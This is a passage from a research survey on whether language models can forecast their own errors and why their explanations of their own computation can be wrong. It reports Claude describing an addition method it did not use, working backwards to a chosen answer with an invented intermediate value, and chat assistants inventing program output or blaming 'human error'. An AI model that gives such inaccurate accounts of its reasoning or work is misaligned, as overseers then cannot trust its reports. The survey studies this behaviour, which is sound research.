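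GPT-3's confidence was poorly calibrated at first, so Lin and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples, mostly additions and subtractions of varying difficulty. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's success rate on that kind of question, whether or not the particular answer was right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the label could therefore be low even for "10 × 10 = 100", if GPT-3 gets most products of two-digit numbers wrong. They could have attached the same labels to the questions alone, so in that respect the training was close to training GPT-3 to predict its success before answering.

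They then tested GPT-3 on kinds of question that were not in the training examples. On questions with several correct answers, such as the one about primes, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a baseline that always gave the same confidence. On multiplication and division, the questions closest to long multiplication, GPT-3 scored 0.155 and the baseline scored 0.153, so the stated confidence was no more useful than a fixed number. A fixed number was hard to beat there because GPT-3 was about as bad at those questions as at the training questions.

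Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned that bigger numbers are harder. They compared it with a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the simple model scored 0.177 and GPT-3 scored 0.127, where lower is better. On questions with several answers, they scored almost the same, 0.297 for the simple model and 0.290 for GPT-3. The simple model's three inputs therefore explain some of GPT-3's confidence, though probably not all of it.

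Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested both kinds of estimate on Anthropic's models. P(True) is the estimated probability that an answer the model has already produced is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and it is the only self-prediction of the two because it is computed from the question alone.

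To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times with random sampling. If 20 answers were right, they trained the model to output a probability near two thirds. A small component attached to the model produced this probability, and the model never stated it in words. They also tried training the model to reply with a percentage, but dropped that version because adding examples to the prompt brought no major gains on new tasks in early experiments.

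When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia questions, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.928 on basic arithmetic problems, higher than its 0.864 on new trivia questions. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the arithmetic AUROC to 0.987 and improved the Brier score much more, from 0.194 to 0.042. After training only on trivia, the model could already rank arithmetic problems by how likely it was to solve them, but its probabilities were inaccurate, and on unfamiliar tasks they were mostly too low.

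This is the best available evidence that a model can sort exact tasks into likely successes and likely failures before answering. P(IK) needed thousands of marked examples, though, so the result does not show that a chatbot would forecast well if a user simply asked. Arithmetic probably also suits this kind of prediction, since you can largely tell how hard a problem is from the question.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the prompt. A useful forecast about quoting a text would also need to rise when the text is in the prompt, since copying a passage is much easier than reciting it from memory.

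### Barkan and colleagues on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (ICLR 2026), Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used the basic design with no special training. They tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they asked the model for the percentage chance that it would solve the task in a single attempt, and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake. The model attempted the task separately.

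Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not reliably better on either measure. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC tended to rise, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

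Barkan and colleagues included reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but set their reasoning budget to zero. Otherwise a model could have solved the task in its hidden chain of thought before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe these models in a mode that many users never see, which Barkan and colleagues call a significant limitation.

A second experiment put the forecasts to use. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. It saw the results of its earlier contracts. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

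Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose because it had become more cautious. Its AUROC did not improve, meaning it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and earned roughly nothing. Even after a run of contracts in which they could do only half the tasks, all the models estimated their average chance of success at above 50%.

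The models' choices in this experiment also make their stated percentages more credible. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its forecast was above some threshold and declined them when it was below, so its forecasts were related to its decisions.

The contract experiment is a weaker test of self-knowledge. To give every model an even chance, Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Because the models do not differ on these tasks, a model that could recognise generally difficult coding problems would do well even with no information about its own abilities.

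### Estimates before and after the answer

A model should be able to judge its chances better after answering than before, because it can check the answer for mistakes. But it may also find its own answer plausible simply because it's the kind of answer it would give. Kadavath and colleagues found that models have more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared the two directly. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their percentage chance of being correct before they solved each problem. The models then solved it with written steps, and Kale showed them their answer and asked again. The test set had 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. The table shows the AUROC and the expected calibration error.

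| Model | Problems | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
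| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Many of these differences are within the margin of error, which is about 0.05 for most of the AUROC figures and 0.09 for Claude on mathematics. The largest change, in Claude's estimates on mathematics, is still clear. Before it tried the problems, its estimates were no better than chance at identifying which ones it would solve, and afterward they were fairly good. On logic puzzles, its calibration got worse after it answered. Kale concludes that estimates made beforehand are generally too unreliable for deciding when a system should look something up or use more computation.

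Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, got much better forecasts on competition mathematics from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its estimates before answering had an AUROC of 0.859, and its estimates after answering, when it saw its final answer but not its working, had 0.885. The first figure covers only the 329 of 423 test problems that had a usable estimate, and the second covers a different set of 4,151 problems. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the two as repeats of the same test.

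They used the forecasts to save computation. The system kept the model's direct answer if the model gave itself at least a 70% chance of success, and otherwise ran rounds of self-correction. It solved 78.0% of the problems with an average of 45,000 tokens, compared with 56.3% and 18,200 tokens for direct answers alone. But using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens. Despite their good AUROC, the forecasts saved only about 5% of the tokens used by constant self-correction, presumably because the rule sent most problems to self-correction anyway.

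Models can revise their estimates as they work through longer tasks, but this has mostly not made the estimates more accurate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) collected estimates of agents' chances of success before, during and after 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. After finishing, the GPT agent gave itself a 73% chance of success on average, but it succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The Gemini and Claude agents had similar gaps. Confidence fell partway through, but it fell as much on tasks the agents went on to solve as on those they failed.

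Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 longer software tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. For four of the ten models, the final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimates after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of question answering in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

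An estimate made after answering is often better at ranking questions by the model's chance of success, as in Kale's mathematics problems, but it can be just as overconfident or more so. The benefit of asking later should depend on how much working the answer shows. A model that writes out "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" before giving a count has something to check, while one that writes only "two" has hardly more information than it had before answering.

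### The Delegate Game

A model has learned from people how confidence sounds, so when asked for a percentage it may give a plausible figure with little basis. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary report on the forum LessWrong, infers confidence from choices instead. In its Delegate Game, the model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate, having first seen how well the teammate did on similar questions. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

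The researchers had already tested the model alone on all the questions, so they knew which ones it could answer. If it passes the ones it would get wrong to its teammate, the team scores higher than the model would alone. Eight of 11 models raised their accuracy this way on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers.

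A low score could come from poor judgement or from a bad threshold. A model that passes on nearly everything wastes the questions it could answer, even if it has ranked them perfectly. On SimpleQA, the older Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too much, while GPT-4o answered too much. The report therefore also measures the correlation between the choice to answer and the result in the earlier test. Let a be the number of questions the model answers and would get right, b those it answers and would get wrong, c those it delegates but would get right, and d those it delegates and would get wrong. Then

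introspection score = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

A score of 1 means that the model delegates exactly the questions it would fail, and 0 means that there is no relationship between delegating a question and failing it. In the example of four multiplications, suppose the model answers whenever its forecast is at least 0.90. It answers three problems, two of them correctly, and delegates one that it would fail. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 1, the score is 2 / √12, or about 0.58.

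The highest score for any real model in the game was 0.32. That is well above zero, but a model could have earned some of it from features such as question length. After the researchers adjusted for several such features, five models (Grok-3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model) still showed a significant relationship on all four sets of questions. The researchers acknowledge that features they did not measure could explain more of the relationship.

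Passing a question to a teammate is like passing a multiplication to a calculator. A later section covers studies that ask models a yes-or-no question about whether they need a tool.

### Silent attempts, wording and visible difficulty

Short exact tasks make it hard to separate a forecast from an attempt. A model can work out the answer in hidden reasoning before it gives a forecast, and switching that reasoning off may not be enough. In the letter-counting experiments described earlier, Datta and colleagues could often read the correct count from a model's vectors before it had written any answer. A model that gives only a percentage chance of counting a letter in "strawberry" correctly may already have computed a count in the same pass. The percentage could still be accurate, but because it would describe a finished attempt, it would be poor evidence that the model can foresee failure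 on a problem too long to solve in one pass, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. Kale's prompt asked for the chance of "solving correctly" without mentioning that the model could write out its steps when solving the problem. A model that assumed it had to answer at once would look badly calibrated even if its forecast was right for answering that way.

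The wording of the request can change a model's forecast without changing its ability. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer in different personas, such as an expert, a layperson, or people of different races, genders and ages. Stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while accuracy stayed the same. An exact overconfidence figure is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the model. Changing the language seems to matter less, since Kale found similar calibration after translating his questions and prompts into Marathi. Calibration was considerably worse on questions about local news that the models were unlikely to have seen much about.

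Lucky guesses can also make a model appear to know the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three times in four. Similarly, a model that always says "one" when asked to count letters will often be right. Repeating the attempt many times, as Kadavath and colleagues did, measures the success rate more accurately but doesn't distinguish guessing from counting. Balanced items, such as those Datta and colleagues used, do distinguish them.

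A model can also predict its success well without knowing anything about itself. Most people would guess that 5,738 × 9,264 is harder than 47 × 86, and a model can learn the same from its training text. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate this general sense of difficulty from self-knowledge. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design, which they had trained on different data. They then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

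| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher probabilities to its own questions, so P(IK) contained some information specific to the model. But the difference was only about six percentage points, so P(IK) probably measured mostly how hard these questions looked.

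Someone deciding when to use a calculator only needs a forecast that matches the model's results, whether it comes from introspection or from counting digits. But the source matters when models differ, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 do on products of two four-digit numbers. If both repeated the general opinion that such products are hard, they would give the same forecast, and at least one would be wrong.

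### What this implies for letters, long products and recall

There appears to be no controlled study in which a model estimates its chance of counting the letters in a word, spelling it or reciting a passage, and is then scored on the attempt. For arithmetic, the closest evidence is the P(IK) results, but they come from a 2022 model with a specially trained output. CalibratedMath includes multiplication, but the model's confidence was recorded only after it answered. Users have also posted informal trials with long multiplication, but each involves only a handful of problems, and the forecasts change so much with the wording of the request that they are weak evidence even about whether models overestimate or underestimate themselves.

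The remaining evidence comes from coding, trivia, mathematics and logic. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success at coding, so a reasonable guess is that current models would also overestimate their success at letter tasks, arithmetic and exact recall. That guess could be wrong, because models have been trained on many jokes about miscounting the letters in "strawberry" and many remarks that language models can't multiply, which might lower their forecasts for these tasks in particular. P(IK) was also usually too low on unfamiliar tasks.

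It is easier to predict which problems a model is more likely to get right than to predict its average accuracy. For long multiplication, forecasts would probably have a high AUROC, because the number of digits is visible and accuracy falls steeply as it grows. A more interesting test would be whether a model's forecasts beat a formula based only on arithmetic load, as Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 against a formula based on digits. This would need problems near the point where the model's accuracy drops, several attempts at each problem, and instructions on whether the model may write out its steps.

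Letter-counting questions contain fewer visible clues that a model will make a mistake. In the test by Fu and colleagues, repeated letters were the clearest sign of a likely error, and a model has to know something about a word's spelling to notice them.

Success at exact recall is the hardest to predict. Requests for a famous sentence and an obscure one from the same book can look alike, and the strings that some models could not repeat looked like ordinary user names. No surface feature would separate successes from failures in these cases, so a good forecast would have to draw on something inside the model. That would make recall a stricter test of self-knowledge than arithmetic.

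## Why models' accounts of their own computation can be wrong

To forecast its own errors from something internal, a model must be able to use information about its own computation. Chatbots talk as if they can, usually giving a fluent account of their steps when asked how they reached an answer. Researchers can sometimes compare these accounts with a trace of what the model did, and the clearest known mismatch involves a sum that the model got right.

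### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, works out 36 + 59 in a single pass. The model follows two paths at once, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit.

| Path | What it picks up from the question | What it looks up | What it concludes |
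|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | One number is near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, but column addition has no step like the rough-size path.

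The researchers also asked the model for the sum in a chat, requesting a one-word answer, and then asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in the chat, they found the same components at work, so the model had not switched to the school method for the chat. It had described a valid way to get 95 that it hadn't used.

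To trace the sum, Lindsey and colleagues needed a more readable version of the model, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude's layers that process each position separately. This network has 30 million components, called features, and only a few are active at a time. To learn what a feature does when the model adds, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of those sums, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active at evenly spaced points, and one for "sum near 92" is active along a diagonal band. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and dropped the minor contributions to get a diagram of the main steps.

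The diagram describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, so the researchers tested parts of the diagram by changing features inside Claude. One test used a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the model had to predict the year 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active here too, although the text doesn't write out a sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This is strong evidence for the last-digit path, but it doesn't test the rough-size path.

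The imitation also leaves some of Claude's computation unexplained, and the diagrams don't show how the model decides which earlier positions to read from. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. The trace works back from the answer "95", not from the explanation, so we can only infer where the words about carrying came from.

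Other models also seem to add in parallel, though not in quite the same way. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in models that differ in size and in how they split numbers into tokens. Changing one group changed the model's prediction for the matching digit. A column-by-column explanation would be a little more accurate for these models than for Claude, but these groups work independently, while a person finishes one column before starting the next.

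Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers. Nothing in that adjustment required the explanation to match the method. A model can still access the vectors from the addition when it writes the explanation, so the mismatch need not come from missing information.

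The steps a model writes before its answer can also mislead. In another traced case, Claude had a target answer and worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate value that would lead there. In a plain-language summary of this research, Anthropic asks whether Claude's written steps are sometimes "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

### Counting the tokens in a sentence

A language model receives text as tokens, so asking it how many tokens a sentence has means asking about its own input. People cannot count the tokens by looking at the sentence, and the count can differ between models because it depends on the tokenizer.

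The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a 2024 benchmark that tests whether language models know what they are and can reason about their situation, includes a task that asks models to count the tokens in a phrase. The prompt gives a few example phrases with their token counts, then a new phrase, and tells the model to reply with only a number. The phrases consist mostly of rare words. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD*, an online record of models' responses to the benchmark, includes two of these items, both with a solve rate of 0%.

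| Phrase | Correct count | Model | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramantesque procrastination lit | 7 | davinci-002 | 12 |
| Coumarouna aquocarbonic apomecometer transmutableness unbraceleted charm wool | 20 | Claude Instant 1.2 | 13 |

The first model may have copied the answer 12 from the first example in its prompt. The second prompt reminded the model that it was a large language model, which didn't help. Two old models and two items are too few to estimate a failure rate. The lab's overall scores, such as 70.7% for o1-preview and 49.1% for GPT-4o, are averages over 16 tasks that are mostly multiple choice. The record covers only 11% of the possible combinations of model and item. One version of GPT-3.5 scores 66.7% and another 39.9%, which suggests they answered different questions.

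The forum post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* reports that, in informal tests, every model tested gave plausible but inexact token counts and was right only occasionally, by chance.

A wrong token count can come from poor counting or poor self-knowledge. The recent models that Dai and Fan tested could typically count about 50 identical items, so they should be able to count 7 or 20 tokens, but it isn't clear that models from 2023 could when they had to answer immediately. A model might also know that it reads tokens but have no way to report how many.

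### Learning about computation from other people's text

Training text may explain both cases. On this account, a model learns to write about computation from people who can see letters and who use machines for hard sums, and it then describes itself in the same terms. Some steps of this argument have better evidence than others.

Models' accounts of their own computation can be wrong partly because of who wrote the text they learned from. Someone writing about the word "strawberry" can see its letters. Someone who writes out the product of two six-digit numbers has almost certainly copied it from a calculator, spreadsheet or program, although there appears to be no measurement of how many of the numbers in training text come from machines.

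The next step in the argument is that such text shows results without the working. Lindsey and colleagues found examples by searching public text collections for passages that activate the feature for 6 plus 9. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which a period started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. Others were a business table with steadily rising costs and journal citations like the one from *Polymer*. To predict the next number in any of these, a model has to do the sum in a single pass, because the text leaves out the working. Training on text like this rewards a model for writing down a result immediately.

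The model then adopts the writer's description of the work as its own. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 is direct evidence of this, though from a single sum. In the chat logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied, the assistant that blamed "human error" for a wrong total described itself as a person, and those that invented program output played the role of a computer.

The last step, that these borrowed descriptions also determine what a model expects to get right, is conjecture. A model could describe its method wrongly and still estimate its success rate well. The argument also doesn't predict whether a model would be overconfident or underconfident. People read letters almost perfectly, so a model that expected to perform like a person would be overconfident about spelling. But few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, and GPT-5.4 gets roughly two-thirds of such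 products right, so the same expectation would make it underconfident about multiplication. If it expected to perform like a computer, it would be overconfident about multiplication instead.

Researchers could test this step by training two small models on the same text, except that every explanation of addition would describe carrying in one version and an invented method in the other. If the models then explained addition differently but gave the same forecasts and sums, the explanations in the training text would be the source of the models' accounts but not of their confidence.

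### Exams that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfident errors to the way developers train and grade models. In one example, they asked models how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to give just the number if they knew it. The correct answer is 1. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

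They explain separately why the count is wrong and why the model doesn't decline to answer. They attribute the wrong count to a model that is poorly suited to the task. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that presumably had similar training data, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. They say this overcomes obstacles such as tokenization, since the model receives the word as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". The spelling they quote from R1, D-E-E-P-S-E-K, is missing an E, so it gives the right number of D's but only three of the four E's.

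Kalai and colleagues also prove a general link between judging statements and producing them. Suppose a model has to sort statements like "There are 2 D's in LADDER", which is true, from statements like "There are 3 L's in SPELL", which is false, and half of the statements are false. If it can't sort them well, it will also write false ones. For questions with C possible answers, of which exactly one is correct, and with no option to decline,

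error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × m

where m is the share of statements that even the best model of the same design would misjudge. If there are three possible counts and m is 0.2, at least 27% of answers will be wrong. If m is 0.5, which means that no such model can tell true counts from false ones, at least 67% will be wrong. That is also the error rate of guessing among three options, and the small models that Datta and colleagues tested came close to it.

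A model can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, so its errors on them depend on how often each fact appeared in training. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Recalling an obscure sentence exactly is similar, but the bound doesn't directly apply because grammar and meaning make some of the words predictable.

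To explain why models don't decline, Kalai and colleagues point to benchmarks. They examined ten popular ones, and nine award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so a developer who wants high scores should train a model that always guesses. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. The average score from answering is then

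p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that counts letters correctly half the time would lose 4 points per question by answering, and one that is right 95% of the time would gain half a point.

This is a convincing account of why models guess, but a model can guess without misjudging its chances. A student who knows an answer is probably wrong still writes it down if there is no penalty. If bad incentives were the whole explanation, models should report low confidence when asked for it separately. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested on coding tasks did not report low confidence, despite a warning about overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues also rely on proofs and a review of benchmarks, and do not compare models trained under both grading rules.

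Their paper gives some evidence that later training damages calibration. They argue that initial training on text tends to make a model's probabilities accurate, because a model with inaccurate probabilities could reduce its training error just by rescaling them. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not after. However, the chart shows the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D, not its forecasts of whether it would succeed.

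### A confident manner

Companies usually finish training a chatbot by having people compare its replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the reward model scores those answers higher. The chatbot then scores better by making up a plausible answer than by admitting it doesn't know.

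*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how well models monitor their own thinking, lists this kind of training among the proposed causes of overconfidence, along with task length and training data in which failures are rare. It also reports that small models are overconfident on most tasks, while larger ones are overconfident mainly on hard tasks. This would be expected if large models rarely fail on easy tasks.

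If overconfidence comes partly from how models express themselves, changing their instructions should reduce it. The survey describes experiments, some by its own authors, in which leading models mostly failed to express their internal uncertainty accurately but improved consistently when the system prompt told them they were good at judging their own thinking. Such a prompt gives a model no new information about its computation, so at least some of the uncertainty was already there but unexpressed. In the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, a persona changed a model's stated confidence but not its accuracy, which also suggests that stated confidence depends partly on how a model expresses itself.

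A model can express its internal uncertainty accurately and still be wrong. A model that would answer "two" every time someone asks how many r's are in "strawberry" reports its state accurately when it says it is sure, although the correct answer is three. Claude's confident manner also doesn't explain why it said it carried the 1 when describing its addition, since a more hesitant assistant might have said that it probably carried the 1.

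### Descriptions of older models

Models' training text also includes many remarks about the failures of older language models. The forum post on introspection argues that when a model has to write about its own workings during training, it almost always learns to say what a language model in the text would say, not what it could observe in itself. Even a model that can introspect might therefore learn not to do so when asked about itself. The post raises this as a worry but doesn't test it.

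If the post is right, current models should underrate themselves on tasks that earlier models failed. A model that counts letters well might still say that language models can't. There is very little evidence of this. Liu and colleagues found one study in which models tended to be underconfident, which they contrast with a large body of work that found overconfidence, and that study used a coaching task unrelated to letters or arithmetic. The low P(IK) estimates on unfamiliar tasks date from 2022, so old articles about chatbots can hardly explain them.

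The hypothesis is still plausible, because two opposite effects could roughly cancel out. Text written by people and programs would raise a model's forecasts on these tasks, and text about older models would lower them. A study that reported only average overconfidence would miss both effects. To look for the effect of text about older models, researchers could ask a current model whether language models can multiply two four-digit numbers, then whether it can do so itself, and then how likely it is to solve specific products. If the old descriptions matter, the general answers should be more pessimistic than the specific ones, and both should be lower than the actual success rate. General remarks may have little influence on specific behaviour, though, as one of the seahorse anecdotes suggests.

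### What models can predict about themselves

Some researchers argue that models know things about themselves that they could not have learned from text. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, say that a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model does not, even with access to the first model's training data. One of their examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". This statement isn't introspective if the model has seen many corrections of its own multiplication, because another model could conclude the same from those corrections, but it could be introspective if it is true and the model has seen no such corrections.

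One study asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. In one task, a model saw an unfinished sentence and had to name the second character of what it would write next, without writing it. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction. At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on types of prompt that were not in the training.

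They also trained each model on the same number of examples of the other model's behaviour. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Prediction by the model itself | Prediction by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did. Its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% even with more examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any training on questions about the change, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

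Models failed to predict properties of their long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write or the length of a reply. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would change its answer when challenged, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Training in self-prediction improved results on the token-prediction task in the Situational Awareness Dataset, but not consistently on the other tasks.

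Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then find the "u", all in a single pass. This would explain why models fail to predict properties of their long answers. If so, a model might foresee that it will say "two" when someone asks how many r's are in "strawberry", but it would not foresee the failure unless it also knew that "two" is wrong. It also could not simulate a long multiplication that takes thousands of tokens of working.

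Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, repeated the comparison with newer models and without special training. In one of their four tasks, a model had to predict a specified word among the first ten of the reply it would give to a prompt. The models got between 38% and 60% right. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, although the evidence is modest (p = 0.021).

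In another task, GPT-5.2 predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose once it had reasoned in writing. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But asking a model to predict a considered choice may simply make it answer more carefully. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation, because that model spread its attention more evenly over the prompt when asked for such a prediction.

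The researchers also tested whether models can learn about themselves without reading descriptions of themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with words from a list of 50 random labels. When they asked it what its first word was likely to be, it often named the right label, although this question had not appeared in training. This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument from training text, because the model's answer about itself came from behaviour it had learned. But they allowed it to output only the 50 labels, so the question may simply have triggered the learned reply.

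This is consistent with the finding about 36 + 59, because a model could correctly predict that it will answer "95" and still be wrong about how it gets there. Naphade and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge of what it will do from its knowledge of how its internal parts produce that behavior. They call the second kind very limited even in large models, though they did not test it.

Models' knowledge of their internal workings may be improving, however. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal vectors and the model sometimes detected it, though not reliably. It also cites a study that found GPT-5 about as good as people at reporting how much different factors influenced its decisions, while the older GPT-4o was not. Reporting the influence of factors is different from describing an addition circuit, but the result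 is a reason not to treat Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake as typical of current models.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism that might support a simple kind of self-prediction. In Claude, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, switch them off. When the researchers changed these features, Claude acted as if it knew things it didn't, or didn't know things it did. In one case, it invented a paper by a researcher, apparently because it recognised the researcher's name. If something similar happens with words, this kind of self-prediction would work badly for "strawberry", because the word is very familiar whether or not the model can count its r's. Nobody seems to have tested this.

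### Token counts that a model may hold but not report

According to the forum post, a model probably knows how many tokens a sentence has, even when it gives the wrong number. The number of tokens is an obvious property of its input, and developers can train models to count tokens fairly accurately and to keep to short token limits. On this view, a model gives a wrong count because it has learned to answer such questions the way the language models in its training text would.

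One commenter on the post disputes this, questioning what in training would teach a model to count tokens exactly. Training a model to keep to a token budget would help a little, but a guess to the nearest few hundred would usually be good enough. The commenter also points out that people are unaware of basic features of their own vision, such as the blind spot in each eye, so a general intelligence can lack access to information that its own processing depends on.

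The reply suggests looking inside a model for features that represent token counts, with the guess that they would appear in some early layers but be mostly missing where the model does its more complex reasoning. Dai and Fan's probes come closest to this test. With them, the exact count could be recovered more often from early layers than from the last one, which fits the guess. But Dai and Fan had asked the models to count, so the probes don't show that a model keeps a token count while it reads an ordinary sentence.

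A model may compute a count that doesn't reach its answer. Datta and colleagues found correct letter counts that the last layers suppressed, and other researchers have found internal signs that a model needs a tool on questions where it doesn't call one. Such a count would still do little to help the model predict its own performance unless training taught the model to report it.

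## What access to calculators and code changes

A calculator squares a 40-digit number as reliably as a two-digit number, so a model with a calculator does not have to get long products right by itself. It still has to identify the products it would get wrong. Access to a tool can therefore improve a model's answers without improving its judgement of when it needs the tool.

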